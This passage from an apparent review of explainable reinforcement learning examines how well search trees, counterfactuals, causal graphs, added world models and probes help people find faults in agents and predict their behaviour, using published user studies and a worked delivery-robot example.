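AAR/AI significantly improved recall for both types of fault. It also improved overall precision, so the extra reports were not simply wild guesses, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.046). Precision was low in both groups partly because repeated reports of the same fault earned no extra credit. Reporting a real fault outside the list of ten would also have lowered it.

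Transition faults had slightly higher recall in both groups, but the paper doesn't test that difference. The published list seems to swap the labels of two faults, one of each type. If the analysis used the same labels, the recall figures for each type are slightly wrong.

Since nobody received a model-free explanation, the experiment can't show which kind is better for finding faults. It does show that a model-based explanation is not enough by itself. People who received this explanation without the full procedure earned 1.6 points out of 20, less than the credit for finding and fully describing a single fault.

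The figure for an untouched agent may be even lower. All ten faults occurred naturally, but pilot participants rarely noticed the subtler ones, so the researchers exaggerated them. In one case, they raised the number of predicted marines to 21 when the agent had only four buildings to produce them. The appendix lists such changes for nine of the ten faults. The altered trees therefore no longer showed exactly what the agent had calculated.

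Only one fault, a transition fault, was left at its natural size. Three branches had identical purchases in the top lane, but one predicted one fewer marine there than the other two. Nobody in the group without AAR/AI found it.

An assessor who finds nothing wrong has therefore learned very little about whether the agent is sound. Adding more assessors helps less than one might hope. If ten people each had an independent 8% chance of finding a fault, all ten would miss it 43% of the time, and if each had a 23% chance, all ten would miss it about 7% of the time. They would miss subtle faults more often, because these are much harder to find than the average fault.

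It is less clear why AAR/AI helped. Its users spent significantly more time on the task, so the questions may have worked mainly by making people search for longer. The workload questionnaire showed no significant difference between the groups, though about a fifth of participants did not complete it. Khanna and colleagues suggest that two-hour sessions were too short for anyone to find every fault.

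### How the better searchers worked

The labels that AAR/AI participants gave to problems offer some clues about how they searched. Higher scores correlated with labels about AI concepts, such as "bad prediction" (r = 0.535), with labels about counting or arithmetic (r = 0.504), and with labels about the game itself, such as "nexus health" (r = 0.455). Labels that only numbered the problems or gave their position had small negative correlations with success.

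Some participants seem to have checked the tree by following the agent's reasoning branch by branch, going deeper when a prediction looked wrong. Others checked the numbers, and one noticed that the display showed six marines when there should have been nine. Participants who used game concepts looked for events that the rules forbid, such as an enemy nexus going from little health in one state to full health in the next.

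Two of these methods, counting troops and applying the rules of the game, depend on predicted states. Following the reasoning can also involve values. For example, one participant thought that an extra baneling should have raised a predicted 98% chance of success. The correlations don't show that meaningful labels helped people understand the tree, since people who understood it better may have written more meaningful labels.

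### Knowing where to look

Lam and colleagues had earlier tried a similar search with people who knew the agent far better. Three of the agent's main software developers and two designers of its architecture and learning algorithms spent about four hours examining 13 games it had lost. They chose lost games because errors in reasoning had probably contributed to the losses.

The group used action values to decide where to look. Early decision points were unproductive because nearly every purchase had the same predicted chance of winning. The group then concentrated on moments just before that chance suddenly dropped, and on decision points where it varied a lot between purchases. After choosing a point, they opened the tree to look for the cause. Action values can therefore help locate suspicious moments, even if they can't show what went wrong. However, this method will miss any fault that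 leaves the values looking normal.

Besides the healing nexus and the impossible immortals, the group found that the transition model had not learned that the lanes are independent. If both players buy in the top lane, what they buy should not affect the bottom lane, but the predicted number of marines there differed between two purchases. The group also found two very similar lines of play in which the agent expected to win by destroying different enemy bases.

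This was a case study with no comparison group and no list of known faults, so we can't tell what share of the faults the developers found. They also worked together and had built the system, so their success is weak evidence of what a logistics manager could do with the same tree.

Their most useful step was to write a script that searched every state in every tree from six lost games for the error they had found, a predicted increase in the health of a nexus. In four of the six games, the agent had predicted such an increase, sometimes of more than 10%, shortly before it lost. They did not report the same check for games the agent won, so this doesn't show that the error caused the losses. But once a person has found one impossible prediction, a program can look for others in far more trees than anyone could read.

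### Ranking damaged agents

Sometimes an assessor only needs to know which of several agents to use. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to rank six agents by quality. The agents played a version of noughts and crosses on a 9 × 4 board, in which a player needs four in a row to win.

The researchers trained one agent, then made weaker versions by copying its neural network and adding random noise to the weights of one layer. They chose five of these to compete with the original. A large tournament established the agents' true ranking. Participants had about two hours to watch games between pairs of agents and could study three charts of the agents' scores for each square. A score was the predicted chance of winning minus the predicted chance of losing. All three charts were model-free explanations, because they showed no future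 moves or boards.

Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly. Overall, 29 of the 60 placements were exactly right, compared with an average of 10 for random guessing. Of the 31 errors, 23 were off by only one place. Seven people correctly placed the best agent and seven the worst, but only three correctly placed each of the two middle agents. Those two were hard to tell apart by any method, since one beat the other in 526 of 1,000 games.

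The charts may have contributed little to this. The four people who watched many games quickly, including both who got a perfect score, placed an average of 4.25 agents correctly, compared with 2 for the five who watched fewer games more closely. One of the two perfect scorers saw 34 games, and a weaker agent won about a quarter of them, so a small sample could easily have misled someone. Counting wins may have been enough to place the agents correctly, but the study had no group without charts to test this.

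Some participants did notice faults in the scores. One saw that an agent rated its moves properly except for the winning move, which it rated below 100%. Assessors can recognize an error like this from the values because the rules of the game determine the correct value. But Dodge and colleagues scored participants only on their rankings, which depend on how often agents fail, not why, so an assessor could rank all six agents perfectly without knowing in which situations the best one fails.

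### Other attempts without a search tree

People have also used explanations that contain no predicted future to find flaws in agents. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people without expertise in machine learning watched a normal agent and a flawed one play Space Invaders, then said which was flawed. The flawed agent could not see the position of its own ship. Participants answered again after seeing 20 pairs of images, each showing a real game state and a changed version in which the agent would have acted differently. According to *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), identification of the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. Some of the rise may be due to having a second chance to think, but a gain of 33 percentage points is large. The fault also suited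 the method, since an agent that can't see its ship should not react when the ship moves.

Searchable video can also help. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) let people with some knowledge of AI request clips of particular behaviour while they looked for faults. In the game Frogger, for instance, a user could ask for moments when the frog moved backwards although the road ahead was clear. These participants did better than those who saw a fixed HIGHLIGHTS summary. Rachum and colleagues add that the HIGHLIGHTS group started with more correct hypotheses, and that searching gave an advantage only after people had tested their ideas.

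Assessors seem to find longer chains of events harder. *ACTER* (2024) tested explanations that showed how a different sequence of actions could have prevented a car crash, but these explanations did not help non-experts diagnose and correct the failure.

The coffee-making experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* had a better result, but it tested whether participants could identify a change in the environment rather than a false prediction in the agent's model. The researchers removed, moved or blocked an object, and participants had to pick the cause of the agent's failure from 16 combinations of object and change. Their understanding improved significantly when they saw generated images of the situation in which the agent would have acted correctly.

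These studies used different agents, faults and measures of success, so their results can't show which explanation is best for finding faults. Rachum and colleagues found no study that compared methods on the same controlled set of malfunctions, and they propose a benchmark to do so. An AI coding agent would receive a broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method, then try to repair it. The score would be the share of lost performance that it recovered:

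score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

One planned malfunction sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99, so a reward five steps away is weighted by 0.002 instead of 0.95. The proposal includes a comparison with no explanation, because the researchers expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real but irrelevant symptom. It has no results yet, and its list of methods does not include search trees.

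### Automatic checks

Programs can already look for leaf-evaluation faults without seeing any predictions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for groups of inputs whose correct answers must be related, even if nobody knows the answers themselves. If a relation P holds between the inputs, then a relation Q must hold between the outputs:

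P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In chess, for example, rotating a board with no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who should win. The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, on 200,000 such positions. It rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In about 180 of them (0.09%), rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.5. A novice can see that this is wrong, but not which rating is at fault. The same reasoning shows a fault in the ratings of 99% and 0.1% for the marine purchases.

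Faults in a learned transition model need a different check. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) compares an agent's predictions with what then happens. In its experiments, this revealed a failed actuator and a change in gravity. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) uses prediction errors to choose which situations to test next. However, checks against real outcomes can only test the predicted result of an action the agent took. The script that searched for healing nexuses could also test rejected branches, because it compared predictions with the rules of the game.

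None of these checks shows how much an error matters. According to the work on anomaly detection, a wrong prediction does not necessarily mean danger or misbehaviour. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the risks, points out that it can, however, make an unsafe action look acceptable, and therefore calls for evidence that connects an error in the model to an unsafe decision.

Someone with access to the agent can use its search tree to check whether a false prediction affected its choice of action. They can correct the prediction, run the leaf evaluation again and see whether minimax picks a different action.

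## Adding a model to explain a model-free agent

A model-free agent makes no predictions that an assessor could check or correct, so someone has to build a separate model to show her what the agent's actions are likely to lead to. The data for this is easy to collect, because running the agent produces a record of states, actions and results. An explainer can train a transition model on that record or fit a causal graph to it. But the agent doesn't use the added model, so even a model that predicts the environment accurately can be wrong about the agent.

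### The agent's path and the path the user expected

People often want an explanation because an agent did something they did not expect. Several methods therefore compare the agent's actions with those the user expected. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, van der Waa and colleagues describe an agent that must cross a grid without meeting a trap or a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

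The method needs the agent's Q-values, a transition model, and a set of classifiers that turn states into terms people use, such as "next to the monster". The explainer can train the transition model separately if the agent has none. The method then has four steps:

1. Turn the user's question into extra values, Q_I, that favour the actions the user asked about.
2. Add these to the agent's own values, Q_t, to get the values of an altered agent: Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).
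3. Simulate the next few steps of both agents with the transition model.
4. Translate the predicted states into words, and report what happens only on the original agent's path.

The extra values fade with distance from the current state, so the altered agent gradually returns to the original policy. The output is a filled-in template. For example, the user might read that the agent will mostly go up, pass the forest and reach the goal, whereas the user's route would bring it next to the monster.

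The explanation depends on how the explainer runs the simulation. One option that van der Waa and colleagues give is to follow only the most probable result of each action. A bridge that is closed with probability 0.4 would then always appear open, as would one that is closed with probability 0.1. Their other option, a chain of states with probabilities attached, would show the difference between the two bridges.

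Their survey measured only people's preferences, not whether anyone understood the agent better. There is also some evidence against contrastive explanations in general. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared explanations of a whole policy with explanations of only how it differs from a policy the reader already knows. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. Leaving out what the two policies share saves reading, but the reader has to remember the other policy. The result may not apply to questions about a single action.

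*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, also compares two paths, but describes the difference by where the rewards and penalties come from. While the agent trains, the explainer trains an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward, such as the goal or a flight of stairs. Each predictor learns from the agent's own experience but receives rewards from only one source, c, and treats penalties as positive numbers:

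U_c(sₜ, aₜ) = |rᶜₜ₊₁| + γ maxₐ′ U_c(sₜ₊₁, a′)

When a user asks why the agent went up rather than down, the explainer runs the agent from the current state, then runs it again but makes it go down first. This requires a simulator or a world model. The explainer compares the average influence of each source along the two paths. In one sample explanation, the user learns that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, and that "going up feels safer".

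This method resembles reward decomposition, but the agent does not use the influence predictors to choose its actions, whereas reward bars show parts of the values that determine an agent's choice. The formula makes penalties positive and then assumes the best action for collecting them, so the stairs predictor gives the value of the stairs to an agent that is trying to fall down them. A high influence therefore means that the agent could easily reach a danger, not that it is likely to.

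In the main experiment, the predictors also used a discount factor of 0.5, while the agent used 0.99. A penalty ten steps away was therefore weighted at about 0.1% of its full size by the predictors and 90% by the agent. Another sample explanation has the agent say that it fears falling down the stairs, a stronger claim than the predictors can support.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared the predictors' output with the agent's choices. The action with the largest net influence (positive minus negative) matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the influences matched it 76% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was fairly strong, and to above 90% when the threshold for influence strength was raised.

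They then tested the explanations on 81 people recruited online, who had to predict whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but nobody told participants which. The first of three episodes was set up so that everyone guessed wrong, and the researchers scored only the other two.

| Explanation shown | Participants who got both predictions right |
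|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each path | 67% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was significant. Each group had about 20 people, and the lead over Q-values was four people. The Experiential Explanation also included the name of the dangerous object, the one fact participants needed. The averages did not include it, and people with the heatmap had to work it out. Reward bars labelled by object might have helped just as much.

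On five-point scales, participants rated the Experiential Explanations as more understandable (4.38) than Q-values (3.28) or heatmaps (3.00), and as more satisfying than heatmaps. The Experiential Explanations had the highest average on every rating except trust.

### Causal graphs

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first affects the second. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses such graphs to explain an agent that plays StarCraft II. Its action influence graphs also label each arrow with an action. For example, training marines increases the number of allied units, and attacking with them increases the number of destroyed enemy units and buildings, which brings reward.

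The explainer draws the graph by hand, then uses a record of the agent's games to fit an equation for each pair of a variable and an action that affects it. To explain an action, the explainer follows the arrows from that action to a reward. For example, the explanation for training marines is that the agent wants more allied units because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

In their experiment, 120 people saw explanations and then predicted the agent's next action in eight tasks. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong answer earned none, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would have earned 8 of the 16 points. According to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by the same team, causal explanations led to better predictions and higher ratings than explanations based on states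 and actions.

The later paper also notes that the graphs' equations describe the environment rather than the agent's policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. To address this fidelity problem, Madumal and colleagues added a model of the agent's choices.

They also had a clue about what people look for. In the 30-person study described earlier, they collected 240 explanations that participants wrote in their own words, and found that these often mentioned a later action that the present one makes possible. One participant, for instance, expected the agent to want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Their new method therefore includes this later action, which they call the distal action:

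1. Train a small decision tree to copy the agent's choices. It has only as many end points as there are actions, so that people can read it.
2. Find the conditions that led the tree to the agent's action, and keep those that also lie on the action's causal chain.
3. Use a recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences, to predict the distal action.
4. Put the condition, the distal action and the goal into a template.

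The explanation is then that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than the optimal 18 allied units, and training more will enable it to attack. Across six environments, the tree correctly predicted between 68% and 97% of the agent's actions, while the best of the fitted equations predicted between 57% and 95%.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each participant saw all three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation, and answered four questions per scenario by choosing one of three actions or "I don't know".

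| Correct answers | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building something with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives two different figures for causal explanations in the first scenario.) Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal ones only in the third. In that scenario, participants chose what they themselves would do next to help the agent, instead of predicting the agent's action as in the other two. A distal explanation names the action that should come later, so it may have nearly given them the answer. In the first two scenarios, distal explanations led causal ones by about ten points, which could be due to chance.

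The ratings followed a similar pattern. In the building scenario, 42% of participants gave distal explanations the top mark for understanding, compared with 19% for causal ones. In the rescue scenario, the figures were 35% for distal explanations and 37% for causal ones.

Somebody still had to draw every graph by hand, and Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible in larger environments. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, find the arrows automatically, although experts still choose the variables. In MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, the variables are the numbers of each type of unit on each side. The explainer replays games by the trained agent and records the variables whenever one of them changes. For every pair of variables, a statistical model f then estimates how a higher level of the first would affect the second, with all the others, x, held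 constant:

effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

The graph gets an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates are all above zero or all below it. A global graph covers all the recorded games. A local graph covers a single state and shows how strong each effect is. In one state, the local graph had an arrow from blue barracks to more blue ranged units, and another from those units to fewer red heavy units. From this, a user could guess that the blue agent would build a barracks and then ranged units. The agent did so, and one of the ranged units destroyed a red heavy unit.

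A missing arrow is weak evidence that there is no effect. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared from their example global graph. One of these ran from red barracks to red heavy units, even though barracks produce heavy units under the rules. Raising the threshold to 99% removed three more.

They also used the local graphs to predict the agent's actions, with 86% to 91% accuracy in four environments. The predictions were more accurate than an ordinary decision tree's in three of the four. But they tested only cases in which the graph contained at least one cause of the action, so accuracy over all states may be lower.

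In the user study, eight experienced strategy game players each answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen over the next few steps, sometimes with a local graph and sometimes without. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier states and see how much each feature had contributed to the agent's choice. They gave eight correct answers out of eight with the graph and four out of eight without it.

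Zhang and colleagues describe this as exploratory. If each expert contributed one answer to each total, four did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graph made no difference, those four would all do better with the same display one time in eight. One of the two published sample questions was which blue units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Someone can answer that by following an arrow, without knowing how the agent decides. The experts gave the local graphs average ratings between 4.00 and 4.75 out of 5 for three aspects of trust, but the questionnaire didn't include these ratings for the other display.

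### What would have had to be different

An explainer can also look for a change to the environment that would have made the agent do what the user expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a taxi that drives away from its passenger at the start of a trip. The user does not know that the taxi needs fuel. The explainer starts with a partial model of the environment, the behaviour the user expected, and a list of possible changes, such as removing the walls or the need for fuel. It makes a change, retrains the taxi in the altered environment and checks what it does. The taxi still makes its detour when the walls are removed, but drives straight to the passenger when it no longer needs fuel, so the need for fuel is the explanation.

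The explainer searches for the smallest set of changes that makes the retrained agent act as the user expected. Suppose the delivery robot's bridge were closed with probability 0.4, and taking it were worth 10 when open and 2 when closed. Its expected value would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and the robot would take the road. This would surprise a user who thought the bridge was always open. The explainer could remove the closures, retrain the robot, see it take the bridge, and report that the bridge is sometimes closed.

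Finkelstein and colleagues tested the method in 12 simulated environments, with a planning program in place of the user. The fastest version of their search reproduced 84% of the expected behaviour in the single-agent environment where it did worst. No people took part, so there is no evidence yet on whether the explanations help people.

Retraining an agent for every possible change is slow. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh and colleagues generate a picture of the state in which the agent would have acted as the user expected. They worked with DreamerV3, a model-based agent, so they did not have to add a forward model. But as a Dreamer agent chooses its actions without consulting that model, explaining its choices raises much the same problem as explaining a model-free agent. The method works as follows:

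1. The user names the action they expected.
2. The forward model predicts the state that would follow.
3. A reverse world model takes that state and the action, and generates the state that should have come before.
4. The user compares this picture with the real situation.

The reverse model estimates p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ). It learns from the same experience as the forward model, with the order of events reversed. For example, if a robot ignores a pallet, the picture might show the same scene with a pallet of a different colour, which suggests that the robot responds to colour.

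The reverse model learns which states tended to come before others, and its training ignores rewards, so the training doesn't guarantee that the agent would choose the expected action in the generated state. An explainer could check by running the policy on that state, but Singh and colleagues do not report doing so.

In the coffee-making experiment, the pictures helped people work out why the agent had failed. Over four scenarios, the 37 people who saw the pictures identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the 33 people who did not. Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. Both groups did worst when an object the agent did not need was missing (27% with the pictures, 3% without). When an essential object had been moved, the figures were 86% and 33%.

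People who saw the pictures also reported more satisfaction and a lower workload, and they took no longer. They reported more trust too, but this may not be an improvement, because they had watched the agent fail in every scenario.

### A change the agent cannot see

The delivery robot provides a simple test of fidelity. Suppose a model-free robot learned its value of 9.2 from a bridge that is closed four times in ten, and a closed bridge is worth 8 because there is a detour. An explainer uses the record of the robot's trips to build an accurate transition model with a closure probability of 0.4.

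The switch to frozen food then makes a closed bridge worth 0, as before. The robot's input includes its position and whether it is carrying a parcel, but not what is in the parcel. Once the explainer updates the added model, the model gives the bridge a value of 6.0 and the road a value of 8, which implies that the robot will switch to the road. But the robot compares its stored value of 9.2 for the bridge with 8 for the road, and takes the bridge.

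If the robot is still learning, with a learning rate of 0.1, it switches after finding the bridge closed twice in a row. If its designers turned learning off before deploying it, it will keep taking the bridge until they retrain it.

The added model accurately describes the closures, the spoiled food and the better route, but it misrepresents the robot, which does not perform the calculation the model describes. An assessor who mistook the model for an account of the robot's reasoning might approve the robot for frozen food, and four loads in ten would then spoil.

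Some methods are more prone to this mistake than others. The table covers the case where the explainer knows about the frozen food and the robot itself has not changed.

| Method | Source of the predicted action | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected consequences | The robot's own policy, in simulation | Bridge |
| Influence predictors | The robot's own policy, in simulation | Bridge |
| Action influence graph | Equations for the environment | Road |
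| Distal explanation | A tree fitted to the robot's past choices | Bridge |
| CausalXRL | Models fitted to past trips | Bridge |
| Model transforms | A robot retrained in the new conditions | Road |

A method that runs the robot's own policy predicts its choice correctly but can still mislead an assessor about the reason. An updated simulation would show the robot taking the bridge and the food often spoiling. The assessor might conclude that the robot accepts this risk for a faster trip, when nothing in the robot represents the risk. Methods fitted to past choices predict correctly because the robot repeats those choices, and they would keep predicting the bridge even after someone retrained the robot.

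A model transform can show that a robot trained on frozen food would take the road. That would help a designer decide whether to retrain the robot, but the assessor has to decide about the robot that is at the junction now.

A reverse world model would not reveal the problem either, because it generates states in the form the agent receives them, and in that form a frozen parcel looks the same as an ordinary one.

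### When an added model is enough

One defence of added models is that they explain what in the environment caused an outcome, regardless of what the agent calculated. If a manager asks why the food melted, the answer is that the bridge was closed and the robot had to take the detour. The model must be accurate for this explanation to hold, but it need not reflect the robot's reasoning. The manager can also act on the explanation, for example by sending frozen parcels by van. Singh and colleagues want their pictures to be useful in this way to people who cannot retrain an agent but can change its surroundings.

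The defence works as long as the remedy does not depend on the agent detecting a change. The manager could also pay for a quicker road and expect the robot to use it, because the added model shows the road's advantage growing. But the robot would still compare 9.2 with its old value of 8 for the road.

Another defence is that the explainer has checked the added model against the policy. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs are meant to match the agent's behaviour over the games they collected, not to recover its internal reasoning. This is a reasonable aim, and such a match may be all an assessor needs to know what the agent will do in similar games.

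However, a check tests a model only in the situations it includes. Before the frozen food arrived, the added model correctly predicted that the robot would take the bridge on every trip, but a model with a closure probability of 0.1 would have done the same. Checking later trips might not expose the problem either. If one delivery in 50 is frozen, a model that is wrong about all of those still agrees with the robot 98% of the time. The agreement figures for trees, graphs and influence predictors are also averages, so they can hide failures in the rare situations that matter most to an assessor.

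A better check is to change an outcome without changing the agent, then compare the added model's predictions with what the agent does. In a simulator this takes little effort and needs no participants. The coffee-making experiment came close to this check. Its agents had learned in a kitchen that never changed, and the researchers then moved or removed objects without retraining the agents. The reverse model had learned in the same kitchen, so its pictures still showed the old layout, and their errors about the changed kitchen showed people what the agent was missing.

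Likewise, an out-of-date model of the delivery robot's environment, in which a closed bridge is still worth 8, gives the bridge a value of 9.2 and correctly predicts that the robot will take it. An explainer needs a model of the environment as it was during training to predict what a model-free agent that has stopped learning will do, and a model of the environment as it is today to predict what will happen to the parcel. An assessor who sees only one of these models should find out which it is before relying on it.

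## Reading a model out of a model-free agent

A model-free agent has no built-in transition model, but its network may still learn to predict the future during training. If an explainer could read out those predictions, it would not have to add a model, and the assessor would have a model-based explanation that also described the agent.

Researchers mean different things when they claim to have found a model in a model-free agent. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that "world model" is a loosely defined term, which can refer to anything from a predictor of the next state to a system that generates observations and actions together. The conclusions an assessor can draw therefore depend on what kind of model the explainer found.

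### Recording the expected future during training

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that an agent's finished value function isn't enough to recover the future the agent expects. In their example game, the agent first moves to an upper or a lower state, then makes a second decision that earns either 2 or 1. Both first moves are worth 2, so an explainer who knows only that the start is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent will take. This example relies on a tie between two actions, but the problem also arises without one, as with the delivery robot, where beliefs A and B both give the same action a value of 9.2.

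Their remedy is to record the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value, the explainer keeps a "belief map", H(s, a), which lists how often the agent can expect to visit each later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning corrects a value, the explainer corrects the map in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1₍s,a₎ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

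Here 1₍s,a₎ is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule is the Q-learning update with this map in place of the reward.

For the delivery robot, the map needs an entry for each way a trip can end. Suppose the entries for the bridge stand at 0.9 for getting across and 0.1 for turning back, and the learning rate is 0.1 as before. One more trip changes them as follows:

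| | Across (worth 10) | Turned back (worth 2) | Value of bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.20 |
| After finding the bridge open | 0.91 | 0.09 | 9.28 |
| After finding the bridge closed | 0.81 | 0.19 | 8.48 |

In every row, multiplying the entries by their rewards gives the robot's Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this always holds if the agent stores its values in a table and both the values and the map start at zero. The values and the map then agree at the start, and each update keeps them in agreement.

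If the robot had learned its 9.2 under the conditions of belief B, the entries would be around 0.6 and 0.4, so an assessor could tell the two cases apart. Unlike temporal reward decomposition, the map also shows which event brings each reward, so the assessor could work out how frozen food would change the value of the bridge. But the robot doesn't use the map to choose its actions, so it would still take the bridge.

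The map is most useful when the agent has learned from misleading experience. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed store of past games. The second agent's map contained too many games in which drawing another card led to a bust, which explained why the agent stopped drawing too early. A separate model fitted to the real game would have given the correct odds, so it would not have explained the mistake.

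In another example, a taxi has to collect a passenger. Subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one revealed two equally good routes, whereas the Q-values would have shown only that the two actions tied.

The method has to run during training, so it can't help with an agent that is already trained. The proof also fails for deep neural networks, which start with random weights rather than zeros. Yau and colleagues still got informative maps from these networks, but they warn that such a map could attribute the wrong intention to an agent. They also consider the method best suited to small problems that are easy to draw.

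### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

The argument about value ambiguity covers only what an explainer can recover from values. A neural network also calculates intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) searched these activations for a plan in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle where it must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no explicit transition model, but its network has a grid-shaped memory that matches the board, and it performs three rounds of calculation, called ticks, before each move. Earlier work had found that such agents solve more levels when given extra time before acting. This improvement looks like the result of planning, although a complicated set of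 learned habits might have the same effect.

To look inside the network, the researchers used linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains, after the agent has finished learning, to predict a chosen fact from the agent's activations. For each possible answer k, it calculates a weighted sum of the activations g:

lₖ = wₖ · g

For each square, the probe computed a sum for each of five possible answers (up, down, left, right or never) and predicted the answer with the highest sum. One set of probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The correct answers came from the rest of the episode, so a successful probe predicts the agent's future behaviour from its present activations.

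The simplest probes had just 160 weights and took as input only the 32 activations for the square in question. They did far better than probes given the board itself. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe might solve the puzzle on its own, and its answers would then reveal nothing about the agent. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network seems to store each prediction at the matching place in its memory.

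When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed between ticks. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. A later route was longer but avoided this. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target.

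In 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became more accurate. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of selected examples from levels the researchers designed for this purpose.

### Changing the plan

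A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The delivery robot's network might contain activations that track rain because rain darkens the camera image. A probe could then detect rain even if it had no effect on the robot's route. To test for an effect, an explainer has to change those activations and see whether the robot takes a different route. This is called an intervention, and it gives stronger evidence than a probe that the network uses the information.

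Bush and colleagues intervened with the probes' own weights. To make the network represent answer k at a square, they added the matching weights to the activations there:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same solution. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. They then added the probe weights for "never" along the short route and the probe weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with weights from untrained, random probes.

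| Network layer changed | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's own route are convincing. The results for the box's route are less convincing in the first layer, where random weights worked nearly a third of the time and trained weights only a little over half. The random results also varied widely between probes. The 200 versions of each type of level were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

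The researchers saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They found that the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. Together with the interventions, this makes it unlikely that the arrows are a by-product that the agent ignores.

The decoded plan shows where the agent will push the boxes but, unlike a search tree, not what would follow if it pushed them somewhere else. An assessor can find out why the agent rejected a route only if that route appeared briefly in the arrows before they changed. Sokoban is also deterministic, so the arrows contain no probabilities like the robot's 0.1.

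Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in another kind of network and preliminary results from a simple Pacman game. They consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. They also had to guess in advance which facts the agent might plan with. Sokoban's grid made this fairly easy, but it would be harder for an agent that took camera images as input.

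### What a wide range of goals reveals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its environment, however its designers built or trained it. The model is an approximation of the environment's transition function, with a limit on its error.

The proof requires an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that never change. The agent must be able to see the environment's full state, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must also accept goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

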